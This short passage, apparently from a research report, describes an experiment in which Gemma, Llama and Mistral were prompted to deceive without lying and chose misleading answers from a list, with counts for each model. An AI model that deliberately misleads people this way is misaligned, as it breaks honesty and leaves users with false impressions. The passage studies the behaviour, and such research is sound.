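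Some models can also deliberately choose such answers from a list. When the prompt asked for deception without lying and gave two examples, Gemma picked the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama for 67. Mistral picked it for only 22, fewer than random choice would give. The experiment did not test whether the models would write their own misleading answers.
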